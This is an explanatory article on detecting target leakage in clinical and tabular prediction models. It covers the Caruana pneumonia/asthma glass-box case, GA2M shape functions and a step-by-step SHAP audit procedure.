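# Finding target leakage in clinical and tabular prediction models with glass-box models and SHAP

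## What target leakage is and what an audit can look for

Target leakage, also called label leakage, occurs when a prediction model's inputs include information about the outcome that nobody would have when the prediction is needed. For example, a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of dying might use the diagnosis code for brain death as an input. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately built such models from diagnosis codes alone, and the models almost perfectly separated the patients who died from those who survived. The models would be useless on a ward because hospitals use these codes (ICD codes, after the International Classification of Diseases) largely for billing and finalize them only after discharge, when the outcome is already known.

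Models of this kind use tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns. Each row is typically one patient or one hospital admission, and each column, or feature, holds one fact about it, such as age or a blood pressure reading. One further column holds the outcome, called the target or the label. A learning algorithm fits a rule to past rows, where the outcome is known, and the hospital then applies the rule to new patients, whose outcome is unknown. Clinical tables mostly come from electronic health records, the databases in which staff enter diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions and notes. Staff keep these records for care and payment, long before anyone plans to build a model from them. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues won two medical prediction contests in 2008. In *Medical Data Mining* (2009), they report that the hospital data in one contest had no precise time stamps, so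 a model could pick up effects of a disease instead of its causes.

The usual score for such a model is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The code-only models of Ramadan and colleagues scored between 0.971 and 0.976.

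Leakage in the broad sense, which includes several faults besides target leakage, is common in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected earlier reviews from 17 scientific fields and counted 294 affected papers. They regard this figure as a lower bound, partly because most of those reviews covered only the text of the papers, not the code or data.

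### The legitimacy test

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and Stitelman, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". This information can enter through features or through examples (whole rows), and target leakage is the kind that enters through features.

That definition depends on what "legitimately" means, and Rosset and colleagues had already given the word a usable meaning in terms of time in their 2009 report. Suppose the model must use features *x* at time *t*, the prediction time, to predict an outcome *y* that is settled only later, at *t* + Δ*t*. A feature is then legitimate if its value in the training table is the value someone could have observed at *t*, unaffected by anything staff entered afterwards, including the outcome. Each past patient has their own prediction time,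 and each patient's row should show the features as they stood then.

Ramadan and colleagues describe an imaginary patient who arrives with unspecified abdominal pain, is diagnosed with appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and several days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. If the prediction time is the hour of admission, abdominal pain is the only one of the four diagnoses that the model can legitimately use. If it is the day after the appendicitis diagnosis, the model can use appendicitis too, but cardiac arrest is still a leak. The same column can therefore be a leak in one model and a legitimate input in another. An auditor cannot judge any column without a fixed prediction time, which Ramadan and colleagues advise setting before modeling starts.

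An auditor also needs to distinguish when an event happened from when it was recorded. Ghani, Walsh and Wang (2020) point out in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* that an event may reach the database a week, a month or a year after it happens. A feature can therefore have an event date before the prediction and still have been unavailable when the prediction was made. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the record system stored the value. They give the example of the "present on admission" flag, which seems to show that a diagnosis was known early, although coders attach it only after they have assigned the diagnosis codes.

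A feature can pass the time-based test without being a cause of the outcome. Rosset and colleagues allow non-causal associations as long as they are of real use for prediction. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that a prediction is useful. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, argue that clinical modelers need more than the common "no time machine rule", which bans information from the future. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an example. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, note that fever or a racing heart may make sepsis obvious to doctors before anyone formally records it, and that doctors may already have started antibiotics. They count such signals as subtle leaks. Under the time-based test, the signals are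 legitimate if they were on record at *t*, but *t* comes too late for the prediction to help anybody. It seems cleaner to treat leakage and late prediction as separate problems, because the remedy for leakage is to drop a column and the remedy for late prediction is to move the prediction time.

Terminology also varies between papers. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) calls the flaw described here "feature-to-target leakage" and uses "target leakage" for a different flaw.

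### Five defects that are easy to confuse

The brain-death code belongs to the most familiar group, features recorded after the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan cite another example, a model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure and had drugs for high blood pressure among its inputs. The group also includes features recorded before the outcome but after the prediction time. A laboratory result from the third day is leakage in a model meant to make predictions on the first day, even if the patient doesn't die until the tenth.

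Features used to compute the label can leak it even when they are recorded before *t*. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, examined public autism-screening data in which a toddler has the label "autism traits" exactly when the score on a ten-item questionnaire exceeds 3. A model that receives the ten answers only has to learn this scoring rule. Earlier studies of such data reported accuracies above 95%. When Ben Ammar and Karamti removed the questionnaire and kept only demographic and family-history features, their best model had an AUC of 0.766 on the combined toddler and older-age data. The time-based test catches this leak because it also requires the outcome to be settled after *t*, and here it is settled as soon as the parent has filled in the form. The review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* describes the same pattern in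 kidney medicine, where many models "predict" chronic kidney disease from the laboratory values that help define it. Such a model may still be useful for automated classification, but its score is not evidence that it can predict the disease early.

Identifiers can leak when they reflect how someone assembled the data. In the breast-cancer data of the KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining contest, 36% of the patients in the lowest range of ID numbers had cancer, compared with less than 2% in each of the higher ranges. A patient's number exists before the prediction, so checking when it was recorded would not reveal a leak. Rosset and colleagues instead ask whether a patient was placed in that group because she had cancer. If so, the number is a leak. If the groups were, say, regions with different cancer rates, using them would be legitimate, although a direct indicator of region would be better. Other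 features can also reflect how the data was collected. Lasko and colleagues describe sepsis data in which the record of each positive case runs from admission to the onset of sepsis, while the record of each negative case runs to the end of the stay. Time since admission then carries information about the label.

Train-test contamination, in which test rows or their labels influence training, is leakage in the broad sense but not target leakage. It can occur even when every feature is legitimate. The developers of CheXNet, a model that reads chest X-rays, at first split their data by image, so images of the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy puts contamination and illegitimate features in separate branches. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) likewise leaves outcome proxies and post-outcome measurements out of its benchmark.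 In that benchmark, three forms of contamination each added roughly 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points of AUC.

The last defect, treatment confounding, is not leakage by the strict definition, but an auditor looking for leaks is likely to find it. The standard example is a pneumonia model that rated asthma as a sign of low risk because hospitals tended to send asthma patients straight to intensive care. Asthma is on record at admission, so it passes the test. Lasko and colleagues attribute the error to how the model was used. It estimated survival under usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know which patients they could safely send home.

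### Why a high score on held-out data does not reveal the leak

Modelers normally hold out some rows of the table, train the model on the rest, and compute the AUC on the held-out rows. This helps them detect overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training rows, but not target leakage, because the held-out rows contain the same leaked column.

A little arithmetic shows how complete the failure is. Let a leaked yes/no code appear for a share *p* of the patients who died and a share *q* of those who survived, and let a model rank patients by that code alone. In a random pair of one death and one survivor, the ranking is right when only the patient who died has the code, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). When both have it or neither does, the pair is a tie and counts half. So

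AUC = *p*(1 − *q*) + ½[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] = ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2.

With invented values of *p* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.01, the column alone gives an AUC of 0.795. A random split leaves *p* and *q* about the same in both sets, so the AUC on the held-out rows is also about 0.795. In live use, nobody has entered the code for any patient at prediction time, so both shares are zero and the AUC is 0.5.

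Stricter ways of splitting the data do not fix target leakage. Ramadan and colleagues split theirs by admission date and removed from the test set every patient who also appeared in training, but the AUC was still above 0.97. The blood-pressure model was validated on unseen data from the following year. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, gave credit for this but still found a major flaw. Repeating the split does not help either. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, explain that when splits put one person's records in both the training and test sets, repetition makes the estimate more stable but around the wrong value. The same is true of a leaked column, because it is present in every repetition.

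An unusually high score can be a reason to suspect leakage. Ghani and colleagues observe that a direct proxy for the outcome often produces perfect performance, but a rough proxy may raise the score only a little. Rosset and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand what a reasonable model could achieve and investigating any result far above it. This is sound advice when such an expectation exists, but even then the score does not show which column is leaking.

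### What a list of influential features can show

An auditor can look for the leaking column by checking which features drive the model's predictions. This is straightforward with a glass-box model, which a person can read in full, such as a short list of rules or a formula that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. An ensemble of hundreds of decision trees is too large to read, so the auditor can instead use an attribution method, which assigns each feature a share of a prediction or of the model's performance. SHAP, for example, computes a feature's share of a single prediction by averaging how much the prediction changes when that feature is added, over all possible orders of adding the features.

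Both routes can produce a list of features ranked by influence. The ranking doesn't show when each value became available, so the auditor has to judge whether each feature could have been known at prediction time. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that this judgment takes domain knowledge, and they don't divide illegitimate features into subtypes because it depends so much on the problem. A leak can also come from a combination of columns. In pneumonia data, Rosset and colleagues found that empty diagnosis fields, together with a flag marking the record as medical, revealed the target, though neither looks suspicious by name.

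How much a list could help, even with a well-informed reader, differs from defect to defect.

| Defect | Target leakage? | Could a list of influential features show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature recorded after the outcome or after prediction time | Yes | Yes, if the reader knows when staff record it |
| Feature from which the label was computed | Yes | Yes, if the reader knows how the label was made |
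| Identifier that reflects data collection | Yes, if the grouping depended on the outcome | Yes, if the identifier is among the inputs; less plainly if other columns carry the trace |
| Train-test contamination | No | Mostly no, since the fault is in the procedure; a column computed from test labels is an exception |
| Treatment confounding | No | Only if the list gives the direction of each effect, so that a known danger appears as protective |

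## Reading a glass-box model: the pneumonia and asthma case

The pneumonia model that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma came from a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. Most pneumonia patients recover, and many could do so at home on antibiotics, which is more comfortable and far cheaper than a hospital stay. The researchers wanted a model that would identify these low-risk patients before doctors decided whether to admit them. They found the asthma problem by reading a model, long before SHAP existed, so the case is a fair test of whether reading alone can reveal such problems.

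### The rule about asthma

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from a database of 78 American hospitals. One method was a rule learner, which searches the data for statements of the form "if a patient has these findings, predict survival". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient younger than 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk. Anyone can read a rule like this, but the rule learner in the 1997 comparison generated 738 of them, and a second program chose between 90 and 427 for each finished model.

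Neither paper prints the rule about asthma. It comes from later accounts by Rich Caruana, who trained neural networks for the project. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule learner produced a surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. When the team asked the doctors about it, they said the pattern was probably real, even though they considered asthma a serious risk factor. Patients with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk cases from the start, possibly in intensive care. The treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

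This explanation is the doctors' judgment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) states more firmly that patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care, but neither account gives the number of intensive-care admissions. All 14,199 patients were in hospital, so admission by itself can't explain why those with asthma did better than the rest. They must have arrived earlier, received more intensive treatment once in hospital, or been less ill to begin with. The last would happen if doctors admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia than they did other people.

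### Why the team gave up the neural networks

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums. The network in the 1997 comparison had about 600 weights, and Cooper and colleagues wrote that one weakness of neural networks is that it is hard to see what they have learned. The team assumed that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had too.

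The asthma problem alone would not have ruled out neural networks, because the researchers knew several ways to correct for it. They worried about other patterns that the rules had not revealed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical case. If doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The team therefore limited itself to models that people could read and used logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight.

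The logistic regression the researchers chose had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the problem in the model. Its weight for asthma was negative, and they could change it to zero or a positive number.

The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the comparison. On the 14,199 patients, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher. The gap looked much wider when Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used a second dataset of 2,287 patients to predict death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. The best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But the same regression method had scored 0.828 with fewer training patients, and the researchers suspect that the way it selected variables lowered its score. A readable model of just 35 rules scored 0.851, about 0.01 below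 the best network and not significantly worse.

Someone who read all 35 of those rules would have learned nothing about asthma, because it is not among the 22 variables they use. A network trained on the same patients, with every variable as an input, might still have learned the asthma pattern.

### How a GA2M works

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a more flexible kind of glass-box model. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate score for each feature. A GA2M also adds scores for selected pairs of features:

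g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, *p*. The link function g turns this probability into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value, as a sum of scores can. Each *f*ⱼ is a shape function, a curve that gives the score for each value of one feature. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each pair term *f*ᵢⱼ depends on two features, so a reader can view it as a heat map.

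The modelers built each curve out of many small decision trees, so it could bend or jump where the data did. They fitted the single-feature curves first, ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and kept 10. The 46 single-feature curves and 10 pairs made 56 terms. They repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the training data and drew error bars from the variation between the results. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an open-source version of the same approach, for this kind of work.

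To make the curves comparable, the modelers center each one by subtracting its average over the training patients. Every curve then averages zero, and the constant β₀ sets the overall level. A score above zero means higher risk than average, and a score below zero means lower risk. Centering also means that deleting a whole term doesn't change the average log-odds. It may still change the average probability slightly, because probability is not a linear function of log-odds.

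A total score *s* converts to a probability through *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). In this dataset 10.86% of patients died, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.105. If a patient's other scores sum to zero, the predicted risk is 8.5% below age 50, where the age curve is at about −0.27, and 14.7% at age 86, where it is at +0.35. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. One point multiplies the odds by e, roughly 2.7, which would raise the average patient's risk from 10.9% to 24.9% and that of a patient already at 50% to 73%. A shape function therefore shows the exact change in log-odds, but the change in probability also depends on the patient's other scores.

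Caruana and colleagues kept the original split of 9,847 training patients and 4,352 test patients. The GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.854 for the model without pairs, 0.846 for random forests (large ensembles of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but they show that using the readable model did not reduce predictive performance. Much of its lead over logistic regression seems to come from the shape functions. The regression used ranges drawn up by medical experts, such as ages 40 to 54. A GA2M trained on those ranges instead of the raw values had an AUC about 0.01 lower.

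The second graph in the model was asthma, and its score was below zero. Caruana and colleagues had found the 1990s pattern again.

### What else the graphs showed

Two more graphs unexpectedly showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and his co-authors suspect the same cause as for asthma, earlier and more aggressive care, and propose editing both terms if further investigation supports this. Caruana later added heart disease to the list, and again he only assumes that the patterns are real effects of care. He believes the old network had learned them too. The rule learner had not, so nobody on the project knew about them in the 1990s. These findings support the decision to reject the network because the team feared hidden patterns of this kind, although neither account describes anyone inspecting the network to check that it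 had learned them.

The heart-rate graph showed high risk for very slow rates, from 10 to 30 beats a minute, and very fast ones, from 125 to 200, with flat risk in between. Checking the data confirmed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients, the database had a zero, which meant the rate was either normal or missing.

A footnote to the table of variables in the 1997 study had already described this coding. The database records both normal and unmentioned values as zero, and nobody can tell them apart afterwards. Caruana was an author of both papers. The odd graph brought the coding to the researchers' attention, but a careful reading of the documentation would also have revealed it, for every affected variable at once.

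The footnote also matters for the graph of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Most patients have a zero there too, and the model gives them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. That is plausible, but some of the zeros may belong to patients whose result was normal, which would also lower their risk. The graph can't distinguish these patients from those who weren't tested.

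The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop above 100. "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" suggests that retirement causes the first jump, through changes in activity and health insurance. The second jump might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artifact. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting, because the data contain very few patients of that age. It presents all these explanations as conjecture.

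The last oddity is in the paper's second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Its age curve is nearly flat, but a closer view of the first two years of life shows a dip for babies up to two months old. Their score is −0.04, a larger effect than the +0.03 for patients of 90 and over. The dataset counts a birth in hospital as an admission, so healthy newborns appear in it as discharged patients. The paper attributes their low risk to most newborns being healthy and hospitals keeping the ones who aren't, which is likely but untested.

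### Is the asthma effect a leak?

Asthma passes the time-based test, as the previous section explained. The trouble lies in what the model estimates. Every past patient received some treatment *a*, and the model averages over the treatments that patients with features *x* usually got:

P(death | *x*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *x*) × P(death | *x*, *a*)

To decide whether to send a patient home, doctors need a different quantity, the risk of death for a patient with features *x* who is treated at home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pneumonia patient with asthma has a 20% risk of death under ordinary care and a 6% risk under intensive care, and that 90% of such patients get intensive care. The data then show a death rate of 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%. If other patients die at a rate of 11%, the model will correctly associate asthma with lower risk, but using its predictions to decide whom to send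 home will favor discharging patients who badly need to stay.

Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on who uses it. Caruana observes that insurers setting prices and reserves should keep the asthma effect, because they need to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive. A leaked feature, such as a code that staff enter after death, would be useless to both insurers and emergency doctors, because neither would have it when they needed the prediction. This is the clearest reason for calling the asthma case treatment confounding rather than target leakage.

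The researchers had stated the weak assumption openly. Ambrosino and colleagues and the 1997 study both point out that their data cover only hospital patients, and that a triage model built on them assumes that a patient at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. The 2005 study included people treated at home, but its estimate that the network could save about $1.5 billion a year relies on a similar assumption. Of the 394 test patients whom the network would have sent home, 132 had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues thought the assumption tenable because the network selected only patients at very low risk and took many of their characteristics into account. Asthma is a counterexample because the characteristic itself prompts the treatment that makes the risk look low.

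The 14,199-patient data contain a better candidate for leakage than asthma. According to the 1997 study, each patient's findings are the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours in hospital, but the model was supposed to help decide whether to admit the patient. If somebody arrived in fair condition and collapsed on the second day, the table could hold the blood pressure from the collapse. Ambrosino and colleagues say that all their variables are typically available to an emergency doctor, but the recorded values may not have been. This fits the definition of target leakage, although none of the pneumonia papers estimates how much it raised the scores. The 2005 study was stricter, using the first vital signs and laboratory results available after the patient arrived. It also excluded length of stay, hospital costs and intensive-care admission as inputs, because nobody would have them at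 prediction time, and used them only as extra outcomes for the network to predict during training.

No graph in the GA2M would have exposed the 48-hour problem. A reader notices asthma because its effect contradicts medical knowledge. Very low blood pressure raises the predicted risk, as a doctor would expect, whether it was measured in the first hour or the fortieth. Most outcome proxies also have effects in the expected direction. A code for brain death, for example, would sharply raise the predicted risk. Looking for surprising effects is therefore a good way to find treatment confounding but not leaks. To find leaks, the reader has to check when staff recorded the values behind every graph, including the unsurprising ones.

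### Repairing the model

There are five ways below to remove a pattern like the asthma effect. Caruana and colleagues propose the first two for the GA2M and mention the other three as possible repairs for a neural network. Each replaces the pattern in the data with an assumption.

| Repair | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Delete the asthma term from the finished model | Asthma makes no difference to risk, and no other term carries part of the treatment effect |
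| Redraw the term so that asthma raises risk | An expert knows by how much |
| Retrain without the asthma column | No other column can stand in for asthma |
| Retrain without the patients who have asthma | What holds for other patients also holds for them |
| Record every patient with asthma as having died, then retrain | Needing aggressive care is equivalent to dying |

Redrawing is the only repair in the table that can give asthma a realistic, positive risk, but the expert can't estimate the size of that risk from the data. Doing so would require a group of asthma patients who did not receive prompt treatment, and withholding treatment to create one would be unethical. The expert has to set the risk using other knowledge.

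Deleting the asthma term from a trained model and retraining without the asthma column can give different models. Asthma overlaps with other features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease. Without the asthma column, the learning algorithm can assign part of the treatment effect to those features, where it is harder to recognize. Caruana therefore argues that removing suspect variables does not solve the problem. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he advises keeping them in, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing the terms after seeing what it has learned.

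Even so, deleting the asthma curve may not remove all of asthma's effect from the model. Caruana (2017) explains in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that a GA2M can represent the same predictions in more than one way. A feature's effect can be entirely in its own curve or split between that curve and the pairwise terms that include the feature, just as 10*x* can be written as 5*x* + 5*x*. The fitting procedure is meant to reduce this problem by putting as much of the effect as possible into the single-feature curves. An editor who deletes the asthma curve should still check every pairwise term that involves asthma.

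For a true leak, by contrast, retraining without the leaked column is better than deleting its term. The curves for the other features are probably too flat, because the model attributed much of their effect to the leaked column. Deleting the term leaves those curves unchanged, whereas retraining lets the legitimate features take over as much of the prediction as they can, which is what the modeler wants here.

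### Later audits and language models as readers

*Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of reading to look for flaws in medical practice. The researchers fitted a glass-box model to four datasets and looked for unexpected changes in the risk of death. Some curves had a sudden step at a round number, which arises when doctors start a treatment at a fixed threshold. Others fell where they would be expected to rise. For example, patients with moderately raised creatinine, a blood marker of poor kidney function, had a higher risk of death than patients with severely raised levels. The paper links this paradox to 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States.

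The creatinine result resembles the asthma effect in that the sicker group presumably gets better care. Modelers in the 1990s treated the asthma pattern as a fault to correct, whereas the creatinine researchers take theirs as evidence that hospitals should treat moderate cases differently. The estimate of 8,000 deaths depends on that reading, and only a change in treatment could confirm it. The group continued the work in a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. *Hidden Risk from Round Numbers in Clinical Decisions*, a trade article about that paper, recommends that people who deploy AI in hospitals prefer models that expose such threshold effects and adjust for them. Steps and reversals of this sort are effects of treatment on legitimate inputs, not leaks.

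Reading dozens of graphs is slow, and *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) tested whether a language model could do some of the reading. The researchers first gave GPT-4 simple tasks, such as finding the biggest jump in each of 31 graphs, and it did well. They then had it describe single graphs and combine the descriptions into a summary of a whole model. Finally, they asked it to criticize the pneumonia model and point out anything surprising or contrary to cause and effect.

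For the creatinine graph, GPT-4 suggested that the data might include too few patients with very high levels for the model to learn accurate patterns there. That is sensible to check, but Lengerich and colleagues reject this kind of explanation for such effects, which they attribute to clinical practice "rather than statistical aberration". GPT-4 could therefore direct attention to a region of the graph, but its explanation of the cause needed the same checking as the doctors' explanation of the asthma effect. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well reason better. It would still need the data documentation, as a human reader would, because a shape function does not show when staff recorded a value.

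### Too many graphs to read

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough to read them all with some patience. The hospital readmission model has 4,456, too many to read in full. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. It had an AUC of 0.783 on 100,823 later patients, as accurate as the best black box they tried.

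The paper shows the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than examining the whole model. The first patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%, mainly because of frequent earlier admissions, 19 of them in the past year. The second, also at 93%, had received a series of drugs associated with aggressive chemotherapy. The second patient's six terms add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7, although the paper says they only triple the odds. The third patient was close to the average risk of 8.9%, and no single term contributed much. Including the age curve, the paper prints 19 of 4,456 graphs, or about 0.4%. The newborn effect was found only because somebody enlarged one corner of one of these graphs.

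For a model of this size, "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" suggests sorting the terms by importance, since usually a few matter a great deal and most matter very little. It gives three measures of importance: the fall in AUC when the term is removed, the accuracy of the term by itself, and the largest contribution the term makes for any patient. It reports that a combination works best. The choice of measure can determine whether an auditor finds a leak. If staff enter a code only after a readmission, and only for 2% of the patients who return, the code alone has an AUC of ½ + 0.02/2 = 0.51 by the formula in the previous section. That is barely above chance, so the first two measures would place the code far down the list. The third could bring it near the top, because the code's contribution would be very large for the few patients who have it. An auditor who works from such a list no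 longer reads the whole model, so the glass-box audit then has much in common with a SHAP ranking of a black box.

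## Running a SHAP audit for leaked features

Boosted trees are among the most common models for tabular data. They add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. SHAP gives an auditor of a boosted-tree model a table with one row per patient and one column per feature. Each number in the table shows how far that feature moved that patient's prediction up or down.

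### The Shapley formula

Lloyd Shapley's formula of 1953 divides the winnings of a game among players who earned them together. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The SHAP value of feature *i* for a patient *x* is

φᵢ = Σₛ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*ₓ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*ₓ(*S*) ]

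Here *M* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. The term *f*ₓ(*S*) is the model's expected output given only the patient's values for the features in *S*. The second bracket is therefore the change in expected output when *i* is added to *S*.

The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when the auditor reveals the patient's *M* features one at a time in random order. Of the *M*! possible orders, the features in *S* can be arranged in |*S*|! ways before *i*, and the remaining features in (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! ways after it. The SHAP value is therefore the average change that *i* makes over all orders.

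As an invented example, let a model predict death in hospital from a leaked discharge code L and an honest feature A. For one patient, the expected risk is 0.10 with neither feature known, 0.80 with L alone, 0.20 with A alone and 0.85 with both. There are only two orders, so each has a weight of ½:

L: ½(0.80 − 0.10) + ½(0.85 − 0.20) = 0.675

A: ½(0.20 − 0.10) + ½(0.85 − 0.80) = 0.075

The two values add up to 0.75, the difference between the starting risk of 0.10 and the patient's predicted risk of 0.85. SHAP values always add up this way. They are also consistent, meaning that if a model changes so that a feature has more effect, the feature's SHAP value never falls. Lundberg and colleagues show that no other additive method has both properties and also gives missing features no credit.

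### TreeSHAP and the choice of background data

The formula uses *f*ₓ(*S*) for every set *S*. The pneumonia model in the previous section had 46 features, so there are about 70 trillion sets. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, avoids going through them one by one.

The calculation of *f*ₓ(*S*) for one tree and one set starts at the top split. If a split uses a feature in *S*, the calculation follows the branch that fits the patient. If the split uses any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. The weighted average of the leaves it reaches is *f*ₓ(*S*). TreeSHAP does this for all sets in a single pass. At each split it tracks the proportion of sets of each size that would go down each branch, and at each leaf it turns those proportions into credit for the features on the path.

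Computation time then grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) describes a faster version whose computation time grows with the depth instead of its square. Each feature's SHAP value for the whole model is the sum of its values for the individual trees. For a boosted classifier, these values are normally in log-odds.

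This is the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP. The interventional version uses background data, a set of reference rows that the auditor supplies. It keeps the patient's values for the features in *S*, fills in the others from a background row, runs the model, and averages the results over all the background rows. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for the background. A feature gets a SHAP value of zero if every background row has the same value as the patient. So if the auditor drew the background only from patients with the leaked discharge code, the code would get a SHAP value of zero for any patient who had it.

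Liu, Ning and colleagues, in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, tested a milder change with a neural network that predicted death among intensive-care patients, 8.8% of whom died. When they raised the share of deaths in the background data to 50%, the ranking of features shifted somewhat, though the most and least important stayed roughly in place. Of the 14 odd points they had marked in the plots, 11 disappeared. Two more disappeared when they also balanced the rows they were explaining. The last, a patient with very high chloride, seemed to be a true outlier. An odd point can therefore come from the choice of rows, but an auditor should check it before dismissing it.

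In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method rests on such assumptions and that studies should report them. A leak audit should record at least the version of TreeSHAP, the background rows and the rows it explained.

### The audit in five steps

The auditor needs a fixed prediction time, a trained model and an expert who knows both the disease and how staff fill in the records.

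1. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative contributions from canceling out. The importance scores built into tree packages are a poor substitute, as Lundberg and colleagues show with two small trees that use fever and cough. In the first tree the two symptoms matter equally. In the second a cough adds 10 points of its own, yet two standard scores, gain and split count, rate it below fever. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives cough 35 points and fever 30.

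2. Read the plots of the top features. In a beeswarm plot, each dot is a patient, its position shows the SHAP value and its color shows the value of the feature. A dependence plot puts the feature's value on one axis and its SHAP value on the other, much like a shape function. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found that the same blood pressure of 180 had very different SHAP values in different people, because their model rated high pressure as more worrying at a younger age. Vertical spread of this sort is a sign of an interaction.

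3. Inspect single confident predictions. Take the patients with the highest and lowest predicted risks and list the largest contributions for each. The expert then judges whether a doctor could have been so certain from those facts at prediction time. It is also worth sorting the features by their largest SHAP value for any one patient.

4. Look at the missing-value indicators, the columns that mark whether another column is blank. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) shows that a blank can predict the outcome better than even a perfect guess at the missing value. If doctors order a test only when a patient deteriorates, and the table covers the whole stay, a filled-in result gives away the deterioration. Some boosted trees accept blanks directly and have no separate indicator, so the auditor should plot the blank rows on their own. Filled-in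 blanks need a look too. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a test in which researchers replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the mean, 38, and only 4 of 11 users mentioned the fault.

5. List every feature whose rank or direction the expert can't explain. The expert should write down beforehand which features ought to lead and which way each should push, because it is easy to invent a reason for a result afterwards. The list should also include any top feature whose recording time is unknown, however sensible it looks, since most leaks push in the expected direction.

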